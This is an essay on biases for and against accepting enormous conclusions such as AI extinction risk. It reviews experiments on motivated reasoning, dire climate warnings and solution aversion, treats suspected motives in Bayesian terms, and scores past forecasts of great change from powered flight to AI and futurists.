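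## Biases for and against enormous conclusions

People who believe or dismiss the idea that this century will decide humanity's future may want their view to be right, while feeling that they are only following the evidence.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by what one wants to be true. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews the experiments on it and distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular answer.

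Kunda argues that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they manage it. Their wish affects which memories and rules of reasoning they look for, and they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to others. In one experiment, researchers persuaded some students that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The first group recalled more of their own introverted behaviour. But in a related experiment, extraverts who had heard introversion praised still rated themselves as much more extraverted than introverts did.

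If this is right, motives should matter most where the evidence leaves the most room for choice. An engineer who badly wants her bridge to stand still has to show that it can carry the load, but someone arguing about the distant future can choose among many priors, most of which a clever person could defend.

It is hard to show that a motive caused a belief. In 1965, researchers found that the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking persuaded smokers less than nonsmokers. The smokers may have wanted the report to be wrong, or they may have already thought smoking was fairly safe and so had less reason to believe the report.

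In 1987, Kunda tried to separate these explanations by giving people an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men had presumably heard the same things about caffeine, but heavy and light consumers among them found the article equally convincing. Even among women, the difference appeared only when the article described the health risk as serious. So higher stakes made people more doubtful, but only people who stood to suffer if the claim was true.

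In another experiment, from 1979, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and one that found it didn't. Both groups picked out flaws such as small samples in the study they disagreed with, and both ended up more confident of their original view. Yet people on both sides had moved towards the conclusion of the first study they read, before the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms. Kunda infers that people accept unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it.

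Enormous stakes may motivate people to reason more carefully, but this helps only those who know a better way to reason. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements showed less bias. Jurors in a simulated murder trial, for example, were less swayed by whichever evidence came first if they knew before hearing it that they would have to explain their verdict. But Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, points out that experimenters have offered people as much as three months' salary without eliminating a bias. Telling them that humanity's survival was at stake wouldn't teach them how to do better either.

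### Motives for believing

People can find an enormous conclusion flattering to accept. If everything depends on what happens this century, someone working on its problems has a more important job than almost anyone in history. She may also hope to benefit personally, for instance if she thinks advanced AI will cure ageing before she dies.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the sceptics' suggestion that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. If so, older forecasters should expect it sooner than younger ones. Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 forecasts with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasts put the event 15 to 25 years after the forecast, which suggests a different bias. An event 20 years away is near enough to interest people, but the forecaster won't soon have to answer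 for the prediction.

Implausible forecasts can come from errors other than wishful thinking. Yudkowsky once gave a 90 percent chance that people would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he called this "complete gibberish" and blamed his habit of inventing detailed scenarios without noticing that each added detail made them less likely.

Money can bias organisations towards enormous conclusions. A charity that works to prevent a catastrophe can raise funds more easily if donors think the catastrophe is likely, and a company may attract investors by saying that its product will transform civilisation. Either can do this without lying, by employing people who sincerely believe in the danger or the product and publishing only the analyses that support its claims.

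MacAskill suspects two other biases in himself and others who take the hinge of history hypothesis seriously. One is salience, the tendency to give more weight to whatever is easiest to notice. We can see what is happening around us, but we take past upheavals for granted and can't picture the institutions and technologies of the future. He gives the example of Li Si calling his own age "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

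Li Si is a complicated example because he was right that the moment was important. Qin conquered its rivals soon afterwards and unified China. But he was trying to persuade his king when he warned that delay would let the other states form an alliance that nobody could ever defeat, so he had good reason to exaggerate even if he saw his own time clearly. Salience also may not favour the conclusions that MacAskill doubts. It draws more attention to wars and elections than to a machine that nobody has built, so it could make people today overrate the wrong events.

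MacAskill also suspects confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks. People who want the world to do more about extinction would be glad if others thought the risk was high, even if it was actually low. They could therefore unknowingly collect arguments for a high risk and neglect the arguments against it.

Some effective altruists have a similar worry about their own movement: its members want to believe their work is valuable, rarely learn whether it succeeded, and mostly hear from one another. Even if every member judged the evidence honestly, the movement's public arguments would be slanted, because the people who take jobs preventing a disaster are mostly those who already thought it likely. Suppose 100 people make honest estimates of a risk, averaging 5 percent, and the ten with the highest estimates, averaging 20 percent, go to work on it. An outsider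 who reads only what those ten write will see an average estimate four times that of the whole group.

The critics suggest looking at the direction of mistakes, since errors alone don't show bias. If reviewers keep finding errors that make a charity look better than it is, something has probably gone wrong. Suppose a reviewer finds 20 mistakes in a charity's estimates and 16 favour the charity. If each mistake were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 16 favouring it would be only about 0.6 percent. But this wouldn't prove that its staff were engaged in wishful thinking. Reviewers tend to examine charities with impressive estimates, and the optimizer's curse makes those estimates too high even when everyone is impartial. One of the movement's critics also conceded that their own examples of bias were a biased selection.

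### Motives and habits of disbelief

It is comforting to believe that no catastrophe is coming, and accepting an enormous conclusion may require sacrifices. Someone who becomes convinced that AI could soon end civilisation may feel obliged to change careers or give away her savings. People therefore have a motive to deny that risk which they don't have for denying that the Sun will one day boil the oceans.

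People also judge what is normal by watching one another. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep under the door of a room. When people were alone, 75 percent left to report it. When three unsuspecting people were together, somebody reported it only 38 percent of the time, and when one person sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, that person reported it only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks something similar may happen when people ask why, if some risk to humanity is real, so few others are doing anything about it. Everyone may be taking everyone else's calm as evidence that there is no danger.

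Other people's calm is sometimes good evidence that there is no danger, for instance if they have looked into it and found nothing. Chemists who ignore the smoke in a room are more reassuring than people who keep glancing at one another. It is a mistake to count people who have never considered the question as if they had answered no.

The absurdity heuristic also biases us against enormous conclusions, because a world transformed by a new technology is unlike anything we have experienced. When the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons, Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" The heuristic usually works well, since most strange claims are false. But it relies on our experience being a fair guide to the case, and what seems familiar often depends on which films we have seen. Carlsmith first thought of *I, Robot* on hearing of the risk from AI, but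 that film's existence doesn't make a catastrophe more or less likely. Yudkowsky notes that a reader may fairly call a novel about an asteroid strike apocalyptic and naive, but has to study astronomy to learn the annual probability of a strike.

People are also prone to scale neglect, the failure to care proportionately more about larger harms. William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 among people told this would save 2,000 birds, $78 among those told 20,000, and $88 among those told 200,000. All three groups may have pictured a single oil-soaked bird and based their answers on that image.

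Scale neglect distorts people's judgment of how much something matters. The people in the study didn't doubt that 200,000 birds were drowning. Someone with this bias might accept a 1 percent chance of human extinction and still feel no more concerned than she would about a 1 percent chance of another world war. The Second World War killed about 60 million people, and extinction would kill more than 130 times as many. Her probability estimate could be reasonable, and the mistake would show only in what she did about it.

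Yudkowsky suspects that thinking about extinction also changes how people reason. The worst catastrophes on record killed tens of millions of people. He says that when people hear of one that would kill everyone, they seem to enter a "separate magisterium", a realm of thought with its own rules. People who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. They discuss the end of the world as they would a myth or a film, making detailed predictions without expertise and choosing a happy or sad ending by taste. He says this is because people respond to descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Human extinction would include the deaths of their own families, but people don't think of their families when they hear the phrase.

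These looser standards could make people too credulous as well as too dismissive. If people no longer think detailed predictions require expertise, they could accept a vivid prophecy of doom as readily as a glib reassurance. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was relying on anecdotes, because nobody had yet done experiments on how people think about human extinction.

### Experiments on dire warnings

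The most closely related experiments are about climate change. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the warnings.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* reports on a study of 97 students at the University of California, Berkeley. The students first said how far they agreed with statements such as "people get what they deserve". They then read an article that began with the same facts about global warming. Half of them read an ending about apocalyptic consequences, and the other half read one about possible solutions. Students who read the dire ending became more sceptical about global warming, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read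 about solutions became less sceptical.

In the second experiment, Feinberg and Willer tried to change people's belief in a just world by having 45 volunteers unscramble sentences. Half got sentences like "Somehow justice will always prevail" and the rest got ones like "Often, justice will not prevail", according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. The volunteers also watched a video that used children in danger to represent the threat to future generations. Those who had unscrambled the reassuring sentences were more sceptical about global warming afterwards, and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

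These experiments were very small. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), Feinberg, Willer and two others called them underpowered, meaning too small to detect the effect reliably, and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people.

Larger studies have mostly found that dire messages don't backfire. Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024) describes a test of climate messages on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Dire messages made people 12 percent more willing to share information about climate change. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 935 climate sceptics to read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article. Reading about climate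 change made the sceptics somewhat more convinced that the problem was urgent, by 0.23 standard deviations. Sinclair (2025), in *Reply to Loh and Ren*, found no significant backfire effects at any level of belief in climate change, though few strong disbelievers took part.

Frightening people isn't a dependable way to persuade them either. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues had found that a threatening message made young adults think climate change was riskier, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* argues that such failures should be routine, because the effects of persuasive messages vary so much between studies. Most experiments also use only one example of each kind of message, so they can't show whether a result is due to fear in general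 or to the particular message.

It would therefore be rash to attribute someone's doubts about an enormous conclusion to fear. Fear may lead some people into denial, but the effect seems too small and unreliable to assume in any given person.

### Experiments on unwelcome solutions

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy. Participants read a scientific statement about how much temperatures would rise, and then a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, only 22 percent of Republicans said temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement predicted, according to Duke Today (2014). When the policy relied on the free market, 55 percent did. The choice of policy did not affect Democrats' answers.

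Supporters of gun control showed a similar bias in another of the four studies, on crime, so the effect isn't limited to conservatives. As Troy Campbell observed in *Denying problems when we don't like the political solutions* (2014), the proposed solution "should not influence one's belief in the problem".

Surveys alone couldn't establish this. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed in climate change were much more likely to support policies to address it, whatever their party. They noted that belief might lead to support, or that dislike of the policies might lead people to reject the belief. Campbell and Kay avoided this problem by varying the policy while keeping the scientific statement the same.

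The gap of 33 percentage points is large, but motivated reasoning might not explain all of it. A Republican who reads a scientific claim alongside a proposal for a new tax may suspect that a political opponent wrote both, and doubt the claim for that reason rather than to avoid the cost of the tax.

There are also signs that a new test would find a smaller gap. Feinberg, Willer, Campbell and Kay all contributed to Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*. Its five replication studies, with 3,216 people, found limited evidence that three highly cited kinds of message were persuasive. The researchers then tested the ten most-cited kinds on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 percentage points, and worked about equally well on members of both parties. None increased donations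 to environmental causes.

People can check themselves for solution aversion by imagining a cheaper remedy. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe could ask whether she would still doubt it if a $10 repair would remove the danger. If the idea then seems more plausible, she has been objecting to the cost. A believer can ask whether she would still find the danger so convincing if neither her skills nor anything else could help.

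### How much should a suspected motive change your mind?

The answer depends on whether you rely on someone's word or on her argument. Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that some danger is real, and a researcher with nothing to gain warns you about it. If she would give this warning 80 percent of the time when the danger was real and 20 percent of the time when it wasn't, the Bayes factor is 4 and the probability rises to 31 percent.

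Suppose her salary depends on people believing in the danger, so she would give the warning 95 percent of the time if the danger was real and 76 percent of the time if it wasn't. The Bayes factor is then only 1.25, and the probability that the danger is real rises from 10 percent to about 12 percent. If she would give the warning either way, the probability stays at 10 percent. It would fall below 10 percent only if she was more likely to warn people about imaginary dangers than real ones. So learning that someone has a motive can be a reason to give their word no weight, but it isn't evidence against what they said.

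A motive to stay silent can also make a warning stronger evidence. If someone would lose money by warning you, and would do it 40 percent of the time if the danger were real but only 4 percent of the time if it weren't, their warning has a Bayes factor of 10. It would raise a 10 percent probability of danger to about 53 percent.

An argument is different because you can examine it yourself. If a mathematician takes a bribe to prove a theorem and the proof is correct, the theorem is still true. Yudkowsky borrows the novelist Robert Pirsig's point that a sunny day stays sunny even if a complete fool is the one who mentions it. Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

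Most arguments for enormous conclusions rely partly on testimony. Anyone can check that Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5 percent, but a reader who can't judge the 40 percent he gave one premise has to decide how far to trust him. It isn't a fallacy to consider his possible motives. Motives also matter when judging what someone might have left out of an argument. Even if a defence lawyer says nothing false, a juror should expect the prosecution to have something to add.

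Even where motives are relevant, we need to know whether together they raise or lower an estimate, and by how much. Suppose a group of experts puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. You suspect that their funding has tripled the odds they report and that wishful thinking has halved them. Together these biases have raised the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the corrected probability is about 7 percent. But if wishful thinking had divided the odds by 6, the reported odds would be half what they should be, and the corrected probability would be about 18 percent. So someone who can name five motives for believing in the danger and one for denying it still doesn't know whether to adjust the estimate up or down, because the one could have a larger effect than the five together.

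These effects are hard to measure. Comparing people who work on a risk with people who don't isn't enough, because those who work on it may have chosen to do so because of what they already believed. Kunda's caffeine experiment was more informative because it included men, who had nothing at stake. Armstrong and Sotala worked out how a particular motive would affect the forecasts, then checked the forecasts for that effect. Few accusations of bias are tested in either of these ways.

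In the debate about AI, people on both sides still accuse each other of self-interest, and the accusations settle little. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said that some large technology companies were stirring up fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Those who worry about AI accuse companies and investors of playing down the danger because regulation would cost them money.

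Both accusations could be true. An AI company may gain from warnings that make its products sound powerful or lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. It may also lose if the warnings scare off customers or lead to rules that slow it down too. Unless we know which effect is larger, the company's interests don't tell us whether its warnings are exaggerated or too mild. Hinton's departure is a reason to give his testimony more weight than a company's, since he no longer had an employer to protect. But whether people will be able to control very capable AI is a question about the technology, and the financial interests of the people debating it don't change the answer.

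Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases can make people worse at reasoning, because any uncomfortable idea will resemble some known error. His example is overconfidence. In one experiment, when people put the odds that they were right at a million to one or more, they were right only 90 percent of the time. This counts equally against a sceptic who calls a catastrophe a one-in-a-million possibility on intuition and a believer who is certain it will happen. Someone who applies the finding only to opponents will become harder to persuade but no more accurate. Yudkowsky advises looking for factual mistakes in an argument before diagnosing the person who made it, and suggests that the psychology doesn't matter if there are none.

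## Past forecasts of great change, accepted and dismissed

People on both sides also appeal to history. Those who believe an enormous conclusion cite the scientists who said aeroplanes would never fly, and those who doubt it cite the preachers who set a date for the end of the world. Either side could list many true examples, but such a list wouldn't show how often forecasts of great change come true.

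### What a list of mistakes leaves out

A forecast can come true or fail, and people at the time can believe it or dismiss it. To learn from past forecasts, we need to know how often each of the four combinations occurred. I know of no count, but invented numbers show why the count matters. Suppose people made 1,000 forecasts of enormous change in some century, and most educated people dismissed 950 of them.

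| | Came true | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 12 | 938 | 950 |
| Believed | 8 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 2 percent of the forecasts came true. Experts had laughed at most of those, so a writer could tell twelve true stories about visionaries they dismissed, but the experts were right about 99 percent of the forecasts they dismissed. A forecast that people believed was eight times as likely to come true as the average one, even though a sceptic could tell 42 stories about popular prophets who were wrong.

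With these numbers, the experts' dismissal of a forecast is weak evidence against it. They dismissed 60 percent of the true forecasts and 96 percent of the false ones, so a dismissal has a Bayes factor of about 0.63 and lowers a forecast's probability only from 2 percent to 1.3 percent. The dismissed forecasts were improbable mainly because only 2 percent of all such forecasts were true.

Enormous claims plausibly have a low success rate. Karnofsky grants that many people throughout history have said their cause had global or even galactic stakes, and that most of them must have been wrong. He thinks the question is whether a new claim has better arguments or more trustworthy supporters than the others had.

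Dismissing a forecast that later comes true isn't always a mistake in reasoning either. Someone who gave each of the 1,000 forecasts a 2 percent chance would have judged them perfectly and still dismissed the 20 that came true. The errors worth studying are those of people who were much more confident than their evidence allowed.

### Powered flight

On 7 October 1903 a flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, fell into the Potomac River with its pilot. Two days later an editorial writer at the New York Times joked that mathematicians and mechanics might evolve a working machine in one to ten million years, comparing the task to birds developing wings. After Langley failed again in December, the paper urged him to stop wasting his time and money, as Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky* (2011) recounts, and the Wright brothers flew a week later.

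The astronomer Simon Newcomb had a more serious argument, which he published that October and reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. A machine that can carry a button around a room will therefore do worse each time it is enlarged, and Newcomb doubted one could ever be large enough to carry a man. He also thought nobody could land. He pictured a wing ten feet square that had to move at a few hundred feet per second, and wrote that once the pilot stops, "he falls a dead mass".

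The law about size is correct, but Newcomb never calculated the size at which a machine would fail. He also conceded that the law applies only to enlarged copies of the same design. The Wrights' wings had an area of about 500 square feet, five times what he had imagined, so their machine could fly at around 30 miles an hour.

Evidence against Newcomb's argument was already available. Otto Lilienthal had made many glides in Germany in the 1890s, and the Wrights had made more than 700 in 1902. Wings could clearly carry a man and set him down safely. Inventors still had to add a light enough engine and control the machine under power. So many had failed that it was reasonable to doubt anyone would succeed soon. But Newcomb thought he had shown that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could do it, and he called his demonstration as complete as any demonstration of a physical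 fact could be.

He did leave room for new discoveries, such as a substance a hundred times as strong as steel. According to Today in Science History, he wrote in his 1903 article that it was "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces that let people fly between continents. In the 1906 book, which came out more than two years after the Wrights flew, he called this only "not impossible".

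*They Wouldn't Believe* describes how Americans disbelieved reports of the Wrights' flights, partly because eminent scientists had explained in print why such flights were impossible. Those who relied on the scientists' arguments rejected testimony about flights that had already happened.

### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He knew more about the subject than almost anyone. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms the year before by firing protons at them. Each split atom released far more energy than the proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used much more energy than it produced.

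Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* and was annoyed that an expert would say what couldn't be done. As he later told it, he was crossing a London street when he thought of using neutrons. They have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei don't repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each split atom could split two more. After 80 doublings, about 10^24 atoms would be splitting at once, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

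Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he had no good reason to rule out others. Szilard didn't know which element would work and spent years on the wrong ones. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium splits until the end of 1938. A sensible observer in 1933 would have given Szilard's idea a modest probability, much higher than Rutherford implied but much lower than it seems in hindsight.

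In 1939, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi what he had meant by "Nuts!" Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, perhaps 10 percent. Rabi answered that 10 percent isn't remote if we may die of it.

### The coronavirus

On 28 February 2020 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in a Bloomberg column that nobody could yet say how large a threat the new coronavirus was, but that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be. He blamed "probability neglect", the tendency to focus on a terrible outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021.

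Sunstein was discussing people's personal risk, which was still low in most of the United States, and officials at the time also called the immediate risk to the public low. But when a disease is spreading exponentially, low risk today is poor evidence of low risk next month. Suppose 1,000 people are infected in a country of 330 million, and the number doubles every four days. The share of people infected would rise from about one in 330,000 to about one in 320 after forty days, or ten doublings.

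People could have known this in February 2020. China had locked down Wuhan, Italy had closed off several towns, and Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control had warned three days before Sunstein's column that the virus would spread within the country. He diagnosed a bias before anyone had established that the fear was exaggerated. A month later he argued in another column that the numbers justified very costly precautions.

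Warnings of a pandemic are sometimes wrong. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a strain of swine flu that had broken out at an army base, and the expected pandemic never came. To judge how far to trust such warnings, people need to count the one in 1976 as well as those in 2020.

### Famine and the end of the world

The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The book sold millions of copies.

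He had some reason to worry. The world's population was growing by about 2 percent a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and India had just needed huge imports of grain after two failed harvests. But high-yielding wheat was already spreading there, and the 1968 harvest broke records. Famines killed several million people in the 1970s, not hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell. A later edition changed the date to "the 1970s and 1980s".

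Forecasters of disaster sometimes say that their warning worked, because people acted on it in time. This can be true, which makes warnings hard to score. But Ehrlich can't use this defence for his central claim, because he wrote that no action could prevent the famines.

The American preacher William Miller made a more precise forecast. The Book of Daniel says that a sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller read the days as years, counted from 457 BC and concluded that Christ would return in about 1843. When that forecast failed, his followers noticed that there is no year 0, which moved the date to 1844, and they settled on 22 October. Tens of thousands of people may have believed it, and some left their crops in the fields.

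Miller's followers believed his forecast but most Americans dismissed it, so it would go in both the "believed" and "dismissed" rows of the table. Those who dismissed it had a good reason that didn't depend on the size of his conclusion. His method would have given the same date whether or not the world was about to end, so the calculation was no evidence. Ehrlich's method did provide some evidence. It used real figures for population and food, but assumed that farmers' yields couldn't rise fast enough.

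### Forecasts about AI before 2020

In an essay that Muehlhauser (2016) dates to 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date the forecast to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but it was wrong counting from either date.

Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate how extreme Simon's forecast was. Simon went on to say that humans would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. But someone can have a comparative advantage at a task while being worse at it than a machine, if the machine is more useful elsewhere. So Simon may have been predicting that people would keep these jobs, but he was still predicting that machines would be able to do them.

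Other pioneers were nearly as optimistic. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range from 1972 to 1989. By 1970 he expected machines far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had become about 15 years later in the space of 11 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky was convinced that people would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

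The most notorious forecast of the period may be a fabrication. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying this. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor could explore the Moon on its own.

A survey is a better guide to past forecasts than famous quotations, because it includes people who weren't eager to make predictions. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists said in 1972 when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent said longer. The first group was wrong. Scoring the others depends on whether today's AI systems count.

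Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as something that might arrive within a few decades. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, he found only three from between 1971 and 1992. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated specialists at narrow tasks, and even the term "AI winter" came from researchers warning one another in 1984 not to promise too much. The common complaint that experts have always said human-level AI was 20 years away is therefore mostly wrong. They had one period of excessive optimism, so their record of failure is much smaller than the complaint implies.

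Even this collection isn't a fair sample. Forty-six of the 65 forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts within each group weren't independent, and the researchers who compiled the list had ties to the futurists.

Some people doubted the early forecasts at the time, including the librarian Mortimer Taube and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Both were right to reject Simon's date, but only Dreyfus gave a good reason. Taube argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal mathematics ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser points out that Taube never explained why the theorem wouldn't rule out human intelligence too. Dreyfus gave a far better critique in 1965, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right about the methods of the day, for roughly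 the right reasons. AI researchers hardly answered him. Muehlhauser guesses he would have found Dreyfus persuasive in 1965, but he can't be sure, since he might not have read a philosopher's attack on prestigious scientists.

Later forecasts were more careful. In a 2016 survey, AI experts gave the dates by which they thought particular achievements had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. Levermore (2023) checked these predictions and found that progress had been faster than the experts predicted in writing text and computer code, and slower in robotics and playing games. Levermore took the results as slight evidence that the experts could tell which areas would advance fastest.

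### Scoring the futurists

A few researchers have tried to replace anecdotes with counts. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) explains that this is hard because old forecasts are often too vague to judge, and even precise ones can be difficult to check.

Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to answer a challenge from the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked how good past thinkers were at prediction and warned against choosing ones who became famous for being right. Karnofsky chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who became famous for their fiction. He commissioned the research firm Arb to find technological predictions in about a third of their non-fiction and score them. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

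| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting the ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty, meaning how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Of the most difficult predictions, excluding ambiguous ones, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on their phone screens. But he also expected vehicles that travelled a foot or two above the ground.

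Karnofsky concluded that the record was "fine", or at least not hopeless. He thinks today's forecasts about transformative AI are more careful than the earlier ones, because the forecasters stated probabilities and spent thousands of hours on the evidence. In his view, these forecasts would deserve to be taken seriously even if they were only as good as Asimov's.

The programmer Dan Luu was much harsher. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil was right 7 percent of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Most of the others had made predictions too vague, too few or too far ahead to score properly. Luu thought they tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they understood only superficially. People who knew a field well did better. About half of the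 software engineer Steve Yegge's 2004 predictions were right, but Luu chose Yegge because he remembered his predictions as accurate, and most of them were for only five to ten years ahead.

The two assessments differ partly because they cover different people, but Luu also applied stricter rules. He counted near misses as wrong and did not score statements that something "may" happen, some of which Arb had marked as right. Counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers the three writers' scores by only 4 to 9 percentage points (last column of the table), which leaves them several times higher than Kurzweil's. The choice of people and the vagueness of their predictions must therefore explain much of the gap.

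Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely depending on who scores his predictions. One of his business partners repeated a claim that he was right 86 percent of the time, but Luu scored a list the partner had cited and got 7 percent. Karnofsky relied on volunteers' scores for predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. Luu objects that Karnofsky's source added up votes across predictions, even though volunteers had chosen which ones to rate. When Luu averaged the votes for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 for 2019 were plainly true.

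Careful scorers also disagree about individual predictions. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay noticed that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years, even though Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had AI models rescore one of Asimov's articles. The models agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and their scores were generally harsher.

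A success rate also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled public bets, according to Luu, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That is an excellent way to win bets, but someone who always bets against great change will miss every great change that happens. Someone who got only 10 percent right could be well worth listening to if each prediction had seemed to have a one in a thousand chance.

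A 2002 paper judged about 45 percent of the forecasts in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, to be accurate. Muehlhauser read the book as claiming 90 to 95 percent confidence, so he called Kahn and Wiener grossly overconfident. Karnofsky replied that people can be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that are reasonably likely to be right. Both are correct, since a reader in 1967 should have cut Kahn and Wiener's confidence by about half but would still have had many forecasts worth planning for.

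Many of the failed forecasts were wrong about timing. *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression, from reading many old predictions, that educated opinion nearly always underestimates what will become technically possible, while futurists judge this better but expect it too soon and have little success predicting how a technology will change society. Newcomb fits the first pattern, and Simon and Kurzweil at least partly fit the second. If the impression is right, we should be suspicious of both "this will never happen" and "this will happen within twenty years", and more suspicious of a claim that a technology will lock in humanity's values forever than of a claim that someone will build it.

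None of these scores directly tests whether enormity makes a forecast less reliable. Arb sorted predictions by difficulty and by how closely they concerned technology, and Luu sorted them by who made them. A direct test would compare predictions that seemed equally probable beforehand but differed in how much was at stake. Forecasts about computers in 1964 included both a screen that displays documents and a machine that ends human labour, and averaging their scores doesn't show whether the larger claim was less reliable.

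### Forecasts that nobody could survive to confirm

Everyone who has predicted that humanity would be extinct by now was wrong. But anyone who checks the record of such forecasts will find none that came true, however great the danger has been, because extinction would have left nobody to check.

Suppose a new technology creates a 20 percent risk of extinction per century on each of 100 planets like ours, and somebody on each planet predicts extinction in each of the next five centuries. Only about 33 of the planets will still have people at the end, and historians on each of those will find five false predictions of extinction. If the risk were 0.1 percent per century, more than 99 planets would still have people, and their historians would find the same record.

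Tegmark and Bostrom made this point about the safety of the Brookhaven collider. Some philosophers would still count survival as evidence that the risk was low, but even if they are right, it wouldn't be strong evidence in this example. Survival is about three times as probable at the lower risk, and a Bayes factor of 3 is far too small to justify near-certainty that the danger was imaginary.

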